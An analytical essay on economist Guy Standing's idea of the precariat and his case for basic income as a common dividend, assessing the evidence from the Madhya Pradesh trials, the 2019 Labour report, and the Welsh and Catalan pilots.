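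The precariat is hard to count, whether or not it is a class. In *Rescuing the concept of precarity* (Standing, 2021), Standing complained that labour statistics still follow a 1930s model designed for male breadwinners in industrial economies. He cited an official British estimate that unpaid care was worth £1.24 trillion a year, or 63% of gross domestic product. Critics who measure precarity with one or two indicators will miss much of what he meant by it. But the same shortcomings in the statistics make it hard for him to prove how fast the precariat is growing.

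### Insecurity in poorer countries

In *The Precariat: a view from the South* (Munck, 2013), the labour sociologist Ronaldo Munck called the concept of the precariat openly Eurocentric, because stable jobs with pensions were never normal for most workers in Africa, Asia and Latin America. He also objected to the language of "dangerous" classes. In a later exchange, he described the precariat as the forerunner of a truly global working class, dangerous only to capital.

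Ben Scully, a sociologist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, made the fullest version of the criticism. In *Precarity North and South*, Scully (2016) showed that three of the features Standing used to define the precariat were much older in poorer countries. One was detachment from labour. African workers in the colonial period often preferred to combine wages with farming. Factory workers in Guatemala still leave their jobs periodically and return to their villages, and many rural people in China stay away from the coastal factories because they have other income. Scully saw this detachment as a source of bargaining power, since people with land can refuse a bad job.

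The second feature was dependence on wages. Standing had written that workers in the mid-twentieth century came to rely less on wages and more on benefits. Scully replied that governments in much of the South were then moving people from farms to cities, which made them rely more on wages. The third feature was a weak claim on the state, which was normal for people under colonial rule.

Scully also argued that many Southern households pool wages, farm produce and earnings from petty trade. A permanent employee and a casual labourer may therefore share a budget, which makes it hard to draw a class line between them. He praised Standing for proposing remedies but thought he had overlooked what insecure workers in the South had already learned about organising without stable jobs.

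Standing answered part of this in his reply to Breman and Munck. He denied that the idea came only from Europe, and said that surveys in Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Indonesia had first convinced him that the trend was global. The Malaysian survey, in the late 1980s, covered 3,000 industrial firms. He also denied that all poor people belong to the precariat. Villagers in India were extremely poor, he wrote, but the Indian precariat was growing among educated young people in the country's 53 cities with over a million people.

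He also rejected Breman's phrase "jobless growth". He argued that more people were doing wage labour than ever before, and that the problem was "growth-less jobs", with low productivity, low wages and few benefits. He estimated that the opening of national economies had tripled the supply of labour to the world market, which weakened workers' bargaining power everywhere.

These replies make the concept clearer but also narrower. If the precariat excludes most poor workers in India, it includes only a small part of the world's insecure workers. The claim about lost rights also fits a Spanish graduate whose parents had permanent jobs much better than a street trader in Lagos whose parents never did. Standing's account is most convincing for rich countries and for educated city-dwellers elsewhere.

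### From security to common dividends

*The Precariat* presented basic income chiefly as a remedy for workers' insecurity, as Standing's papers of the 1980s had. Over the following years he gave more weight to a second argument, that everybody owns a share of society's common wealth. This was a change of emphasis, since he had already used the term "social dividend" in 1988.

*The Corruption of Capitalism* (2016) is about rentiers, people and companies that receive income from owning something scarce. Landlords are the classic example, but Standing also included the owners of patents and digital platforms. He objected to calling such an economy a free market, since a patent prevents competition for twenty years. In a passage quoted in Resilience's review, he called it "the most unfree market system ever created". If a growing share of income goes to owners, higher output does little to raise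 wages, and governments need another way to share the gains.

In *Plunder of the Commons* (2019), he asked who should own this wealth. The commons are resources that belong to everyone, which for Standing include land, water, forests, public services and inherited knowledge. His model was the Charter of the Forest of 1217, which protected ordinary English people's rights to use the royal forests. He argued that governments had since let private owners take over much of the commons, and that the public deserved compensation.

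He took another part of the argument from Thomas Paine, the eighteenth-century radical. In a 2017 interview with Moon Magazine, *Guy Standing on an economy that works for everyone*, he said that anyone's wealth owes far more to earlier generations than to their own efforts. He argued that people who defend private inheritance already accept that someone may receive wealth they did not earn, so they should also accept that everybody can inherit a part of what society has built up.

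Common dividends are his practical version of this idea. The state charges those who profit from common resources, puts the money into a fund and pays the proceeds equally to every legal resident. In the World Economic Forum's *The precariat, populism and robots* (2016), he set out several sources of money, including rental income from assets of all kinds, savings from abolishing subsidies, and a levy on digital platforms, which he described as labour brokers that take 20–30% of each transaction. He later proposed a levy on salmon farms.

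A simple calculation shows how large such a fund would have to be. In a country with 50 million adults, a dividend of £100 a month would cost £60 billion a year. If the fund paid out only a 4% annual return and kept its capital, it would need

£60 billion ÷ 0.04 = £1.5 trillion

Few governments could build that up quickly. They could pay out the levies directly instead of saving them, but the payments would then rise and fall with each year's revenue.

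The new argument gives Standing a better answer to the old objection that hard workers would be supporting idlers. Shareholders don't have to prove they work hard to receive a dividend, and in his view neither should the co-owners of the commons. But a right to a share of common wealth doesn't guarantee a secure income. The share might be worth £20 a month or £2,000, depending on the size of the fund rather than the cost of food and rent. To guarantee security, a government might have to add money from ordinary taxes, and it would then need the older argument as well.

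In *UBI improves lives, enhances freedom and is a matter of social justice*, a 2018 article for The Economist, Standing argued for basic income, putting social justice first, followed by freedom and basic security. In a London lecture, *The ethical and economic case for Basic Income* (Standing, 2025), he defined basic income as an economic right, with a smaller payment for each child.

He has since applied the idea of the commons to the sea in *The Blue Commons* (2022) and to education in *Human Capital: The Tragedy of the Education Commons* (2026). The later book treats education as a common good that privatisation and private finance have damaged. Standing made the same case in several articles that year, including one for Prospect magazine on private finance in British education. The subject connects his two main interests, the commons and the precariat, because the educated part of the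 precariat was promised careers in return for its qualifications.

### Automation and AI

Standing has never based his case for basic income on the disappearance of jobs. In *The Precariat* he wrote that the spread of insecure labour "was not technologically determined" and blamed it on the choices of governments and companies. In *The Economist* he denied that the case for basic income depended on robots and AI causing mass unemployment. In his 2021 interview with Tazzioli, he rejected the prospect of mass redundancy and said that technology was instead increasing inequality, insecurity and unpaid work. On digital platforms, for example, a driver or courier may have plenty of work but wait for it without pay and give the platform a share of the earnings from every job.

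His most recent article on the subject, "Basic income as a right to shared wealth", came out in The Humanist Review of AI on 18 November 2026 and is listed under *Recent Publications* on his website. Its title matches the argument of his books since 2016. Neither this title nor that of a podcast interview from 28 November 2025, "How the system is failing the 99%", suggests that he has adopted the argument from job loss. Titles are weak evidence, however, and he made his statements about redundancy before AI could do much of the work it does now. His reason for supporting basic income appears unchanged, but it is uncertain whether he still expects jobs to survive.

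Many newer supporters expect the opposite. The British minister Jason Stockwood called for a basic income to cushion job losses from AI, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) describes the American writer Martin Ford's argument that if jobs no longer give people money to spend, something else must, or businesses will lose their customers.

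This argument depends on forecasts. Mureithi (2026) reports in *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income Security* that the head of Germany's employment agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs there over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear. If she is right, Germany will need retraining and support for people who change jobs, but paying everyone permanently will need a different justification. Standing's argument from common wealth would apply whether or not she is right, and large job losses would strengthen it because more of the economy's income would go to the owners of machines.

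Some AI company leaders have moved closer to his position on ownership. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, as Knight (2026) reported in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*. One alternative he favoured was a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in what AI produces. Standing had proposed such a fund a decade earlier, financed partly by a levy on technology companies.

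## Advising governments and testing basic income, 1994–2026

Standing advised several governments while he worked at the ILO, but only his work in South Africa led towards a national proposal for basic income. He was economic adviser to the labour minister from 1994, the year of the country's first democratic election, to 1996. In 1995–96 he was also research director of the Presidential Labour Market Commission. His résumé lists both roles but does not describe what he recommended. In 1996 the ILO published *Restructuring the Labour Market*, a study of South Africa that he wrote with the economists John Sender and John Weeks.

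From 2000 to 2002 he advised the Taylor Committee, which the South African government had appointed to review social security. The country paid grants to poor pensioners, disabled people and young children, but most unemployed adults received nothing. In its report, *Transforming the Present* (2002), the committee supported a basic income grant for everyone but thought the state was not yet ready to pay one. It proposed raising the age limit for child grants from 7 to 18 by 2006, then extending a grant to the whole population by 2015 and dropping the means test.

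The committee did not set the amount or explain how to finance it, according to the Mail & Guardian's *‘Small chance of BIG now’* (2002). It based its calculations on R100 a month, then about ten US dollars, which it expected would "nearly completely eliminate" extreme poverty. The Mail & Guardian's *Much ado about a very small grant* (2002) put the yearly cost at R46 billion, of which the state could recover R22 billion by taxing better-off recipients, leaving a net cost of R24 billion.

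Zola Skweyiya, the minister of social development, supported the principle but did not expect a grant soon. According to the Mail & Guardian, he told reporters that the public service could not deliver the grants it already owed people, and added that this was his own view, not the Cabinet's. His objection was only partly convincing, because a universal grant spares officials from checking incomes, although they would still have to identify and pay tens of millions of people. Other ministers objected on principle, saying that South Africa should not become a welfare state.

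The government did not adopt the grant. Standing continued to argue for it in *A Basic Income Grant for South Africa* (2003), edited with the economist Michael Samson. In 2007 he reviewed labour market policy for the labour minister. It is unclear how much of the Taylor Committee's recommendation came from him.

The idea returned during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the government introduced a relief grant for adults without an income. In 2021 a panel advised the government to make the grant permanent and then raise it to the food poverty line of R595 a month, according to BusinessLIVE's *Panel recommends phased introduction of basic income support* (2021). UBIC (2024), a campaign coalition, credits the grant with bringing civil society groups together behind a universal income. The grant fills the gap the Taylor Committee identified, but it is not a basic income because it is means-tested.

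### The trials in Madhya Pradesh

Standing helped to test a basic income in two trials in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. UNICEF paid for the trials, and the national federation of SEWA, the women's union with which his ILO programme had done its early fieldwork, coordinated them. The fullest account is *Basic Income* (Davala, Jhabvala and colleagues, 2015), which Standing co-wrote.

For the larger trial, an independent group identified villages with similar access to schools, doctors, roads, buses and ration shops. The team then drew ten villages where SEWA was active and ten where it was not. It randomly chose four from each group to receive payments and used the other 12 for comparison. Including both groups let the team test whether a basic income works better when people also have an organisation to represent them. The team paid whole villages because it expected that paying only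 some households would cause resentment or lead recipients to share the money.

From June 2011, each adult in the eight villages received 200 rupees a month and each child 100. After a year, the team raised the amounts to 300 and 150 to keep up with inflation. Payments ended in November 2012. For a family at the poverty line, the original payments equalled about 30% of its spending. In a smaller trial, people in one tribal village received the higher rates for a year, and another village served as a comparison.

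The usual figure of "more than 6,000" recipients matches the number of people eligible, 5,547 in the eight villages and 756 in the tribal one. Many were not paid at first because they had no bank account or proof of identity. About 220 people, mainly from rich farming families, refused the money at first. The book's figure of 5,850 people paid for a year or more includes an earlier trial in Delhi.

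| Outcome | Villages with payments | Comparison villages |
|---|---|---|
| Children of normal weight for their age | 39% rising to 59% | a rise about half as large |
| Girls aged 14–18 in school, at the end | 65% | 36% |
| Boys aged 14–18 in school, at the end | 84% | 66% |
| Households that reduced their debt | 12.5% | 5% |
| Adults mainly in casual labour, at the end | 17% | 22% |
| Tribal trial: people mainly farming for themselves | 40% rising to 62% | 42% falling to 36% |
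| Tribal trial: people mainly in wage labour | 55% falling to 27% | 50% rising to 51% |
| Tribal trial: households that reduced their debt | 73% | 18% |

The findings on work matter most to Standing's argument, because the most common objection to basic income is that people will stop working. In the larger trial, women worked more hours, and men's hours did not change significantly. People did less work for wages and more on their own land. In the tribal village they also bought animals, and the number of goats and chickens rose from 424 to 633, while the number in the comparison village fell.

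Debt helps to explain the change. Village moneylenders commonly charged 3% a month, or about 43% a year compounded. Some men repaid a landlord by working for him for a year at less than the market wage, and many borrowed again before they were free. One labourer, Gumaan Singh, had been bonded in this way for nearly 35 years. He left bonded labour during the trial and said that without the payments he might still be in it.

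Davala and colleagues concluded that the payments were worth more than their face value. A family with cash could avoid an expensive loan, and lenders sometimes charged less because they knew they would be repaid. This explanation is persuasive but depends on cash being scarce, so the effect would be much smaller where most people can borrow from a bank.

According to the book, only 5% of recipient households had increased their debt by the end of the trial, compared with 58% of the others. The 5% looks wrong and may be a misprint, because the share among recipients had been 46% eight months into the trial.

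The nutrition result is encouraging, but the payments can account for only about half of the 20-point rise, because the comparison villages also improved by about 10 percentage points. The starting weights came from village childcare workers' records, while the team weighed the children itself at the end. The team argued that errors in the old records should be similar in both sets of villages, which is reasonable but hard to check.

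Teenage school enrolment was much higher among recipients' families than among other families, even though recipients' children had further to travel. Recipients also moved their children to private schools faster than other families did, an awkward result for Standing, who has since written against the privatisation of education.

### How far to trust the Indian results

The trials' evaluators were not neutral. Renana Jhabvala, a co-author of the book, was president of SEWA's national federation, and she and Standing presented the first findings together, as Health Issues India reported. Another co-author had been a research director at the federation, according to Governance Now's *Universal Basic Income*. Standing had campaigned for basic income for 25 years.

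As precautions, the team had an outside body draw the sample and used student interviewers who did not know the purpose of the survey. But the villagers knew who was paying them and that the results would go to the government, so anyone who wanted the money to continue had a reason to report good news. Halfway through, 68% of parents in the paid villages said their children were doing better at school, compared with 36% elsewhere. School records showed no significant difference in performance over the year, so weights and enrolment are better evidence than opinions.

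The first survey was also poor. The research institute that carried out much of it interviewed mostly heads of household, and 86% of the main respondents were men. The team relied more on the final survey, in which people had to remember how they had lived before the payments.

The small number of villages is a more basic limit. The surveys covered 11,231 people, but the random choice was among only 20 villages, and people in the same village are not independent cases because they share a school, weather and harvest. According to the book, its enrolment estimates may look more precise than they are for this reason. The tribal trial compared only two villages, so a failed well or a new employer in either could have produced much of the difference between them.

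Short trials paid for by outsiders also cannot test everything about a permanent policy. Villagers who know the money will end may save it or buy a goat, while people with a lifelong income might make different choices. Nobody in the villages paid extra tax to finance the grants, and the trials were too small to affect wages or prices across the state. The trials are good evidence that poor villagers used small, regular payments sensibly, but much weaker evidence about what a national scheme would do. Even so, they helped to fill a gap, because very few Indian cash transfer programmes had been rigorously evaluated, according to J-PAL (2018), a network of researchers who run randomised trials.

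The first findings reached the deputy chairman of India's Planning Commission in 2013. India has not introduced a basic income, but cash payments have become common. A BBC report, *A wage for housework*, counts 118 million women in 12 states who receive unconditional transfers. These schemes leave out men and many women, and there is no evidence that the trials prompted them.

### The report for John McDonnell

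In 2019 Standing wrote a report that John McDonnell, the Labour Party's Shadow Chancellor, had requested as a contribution to party policy. The Progressive Economy Forum, a group of left-leaning economists that included Standing, supported the work and launched the report with McDonnell on 7 May. McDonnell called it "an important contribution to the debate around inequality", as quoted in The Independent's *Universal basic income*. The party did not commit to Standing's conclusions.

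Standing (2019), in *Basic Income as Common Dividends*, proposed at least one trial of each of five models.

| Model | What people would receive |
|---|---|
| A | £100 per adult and £50 per child, apparently each week, replacing means-tested benefits except help with housing |
| B | £70 a week per working-age adult and £20 per child, with tax on all earnings and means-tested benefits reduced to match |
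| C | £50 a week per adult on top of existing benefits, possibly for one year |
| D | Existing benefits, without conditions such as looking for work |
| E | A cash grant for homeless people |

Only the first three models resemble a basic income. Standing included the fourth because it would be a cheap way to test whether conditions on benefits do any good. He suggested a budget of up to £5 million for each of the first four models. At £100 a week an adult would receive £5,200 a year, so £5 million would pay about 960 adults for one year or 480 for two, before counting children, research costs or savings on other benefits. The "community" in such a trial would be a village or a few streets.

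The BBC reported in 2019 that Standing expected a national scheme to start at about £48 a week. None of his five models uses that amount. In his report it appears as a proposal by the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, to abolish the tax-free personal allowance and pay everyone the money instead. The allowance was then £12,500 and the basic tax rate 20%, which gives

£12,500 × 0.20 ÷ 52 ≈ £48 a week

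An ordinary taxpayer would lose £48 in tax relief and receive £48 in cash. People who earned too little to use the allowance would gain, and those on higher tax rates would lose. The government could therefore afford the payment fairly easily, but nobody could live on it. A single adult over 25 on Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, received about £73 a week plus help with rent. If £48 had replaced that benefit, the poorest claimants would have been worse off.

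Standing proposed starting with a low payment and keeping other support in place. Disabled people would receive extra, and the basic payment would rise as his proposed commons fund grew. This deals with the danger to claimants, but the early payments would provide little of the security he wanted from a basic income.

On cost, Standing pointed out that Britain had 1,156 tax reliefs and that 209 of them cost the Treasury more than £400 billion a year. He accepted that a government could not easily recover all of that money. The figure is also less helpful than it looks, because the personal allowance is a very large relief and the state can spend the money from abolishing it only once. He promised no dramatic increase in income tax, but conceded that extending Model A to the whole country would require higher taxes, cuts elsewhere or a large fund.

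Standing was too confident that basic income leads people to work more. He wrote that there was extensive evidence for this, and then cited a Finnish trial in which removing the duty to look for a job had made no difference to employment. That result is evidence against the claim that basic income makes people lazy, but it does not show that they work more.

Labour lost the general election in December 2019, so McDonnell never had the chance to order the trials.

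### Why Standing wanted pilots at all

Standing does not think the case for basic income depends on trials. In *Basic Income Pilots*, an article on designing them, he argued that pilots are not strictly necessary but can rebut prejudices and show how best to introduce the policy. In the 2019 report he called the case for basic income fundamentally ethical and warned that governments might use pilots as an excuse for delay. Partly for that reason, he recommended that pilots last one or two years.

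This position is consistent, since no experiment can settle whether people have a right to a share of common wealth. But it makes the trials a one-sided test, because good results could help persuade the public while Standing would still believe people are owed the money if the results were bad. A government choosing between a basic income and better schools has more reason than he does to care about the results, because it needs to know what each would achieve.

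He also opposed choosing individuals by lottery, as in a standard randomised trial. He preferred to pay everyone in a place, because neighbours influence one another and extra spending helps local shops. He was right that a lottery would miss these effects. But comparing one paid town with one other has the same problem as the tribal trial, so his method needs many towns and a much larger budget.

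### Wales and Catalonia

According to his résumé, Standing joined the technical advisory panels for two pilots, in Wales and Catalonia, in 2022. Some biographies describe him as deputy chair of the Welsh panel, appointed in 2021. "Member" is the safer description, because he does not claim the higher title himself. He advised on both pilots, and the governments made the decisions.

The Welsh pilot was for young people leaving local authority care. Anyone eligible who turned 18 between July 2022 and June 2023 could receive £1,600 a month for two years, or £1,280 after tax. In total, 644 people took part, 97% of those eligible. Paying them all for the full two years would cost about £24.7 million before tax.

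The latest results are in the Welsh Government's *Basic income for care leavers in Wales pilot evaluation*, published on 26 February 2026. They come from interviews with recipients and group discussions with the professionals who supported them. Many recipients said they had felt less stressed and more in control of their lives. Some could afford to take a course or wait for a suitable job, while others felt less urgency about finding work. Some professionals had better conversations with young people who no longer needed help with money. Others lost touch with vulnerable recipients, and a few reported that recipients had spent the money on drugs.

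When the payments ended, some recipients moved to Universal Credit, used up their savings or fell into debt, and many wished they had saved more. Few of those interviewed had used the financial advice on offer. The interviews help explain how the money affected people, but they cannot show how common those effects were or what would have happened without the money.

Measured results should come in summer 2027, when Hutt (2026), the minister responsible, expected the final report, with an assessment of value for money. Westlake, Holland and colleagues, in *The basic income for care leavers in Wales pilot evaluation*, described the study as quasi-experimental, meaning that recipients were not chosen by lottery. The researchers will compare recipients with similar care leavers who did not receive the money.

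The payment was regular, individual and unconditional, but not universal. Care leavers often lack the family help that other 18-year-olds can rely on, so they may benefit more from the same sum, and its sudden end may hurt them more. Paying 644 people scattered across Wales also cannot show how employers, landlords or neighbours would react if everyone were paid. Extending the £19,200 a year to all of Wales's adults, about 2.5 million people, would cost £48 billion, far more than the Welsh Government's entire budget.

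The Catalan plan would have come closer to testing a universal payment. The regional government's pilot office published its *Draft proposal for the design of a Universal Basic Income Pilot Plan* (2022) that spring. The later plan was to pay 5,000 people €800 a month for two years, at a cost of up to €96 million. Knight (2023) wrote for BIEN that half would be chosen at random from across Catalonia and the other half would be the residents of two municipalities. Researchers could have used the first group to study effects on individuals and the second to look for the community effects that Standing considered important, although two municipalities would have been a very small sample.

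The pilot was due to start in January 2023, but the minority government needed parliament to approve the money. Of the opposition parties, only the left-wing En Comú Podem and the CUP supported it. The Socialists, who had agreed to pass the rest of the budget, voted against the pilot with Junts, the People's Party, Ciudadanos and Vox, according to Catalan News' *Catalan universal basic income pilot program voted down by opposition*. The newspaper Ara dates the defeat to March 2023, when the pilot was ready to begin. The pilot still had no funding after the Socialist Salvador Illa became president of Catalonia in 2024.
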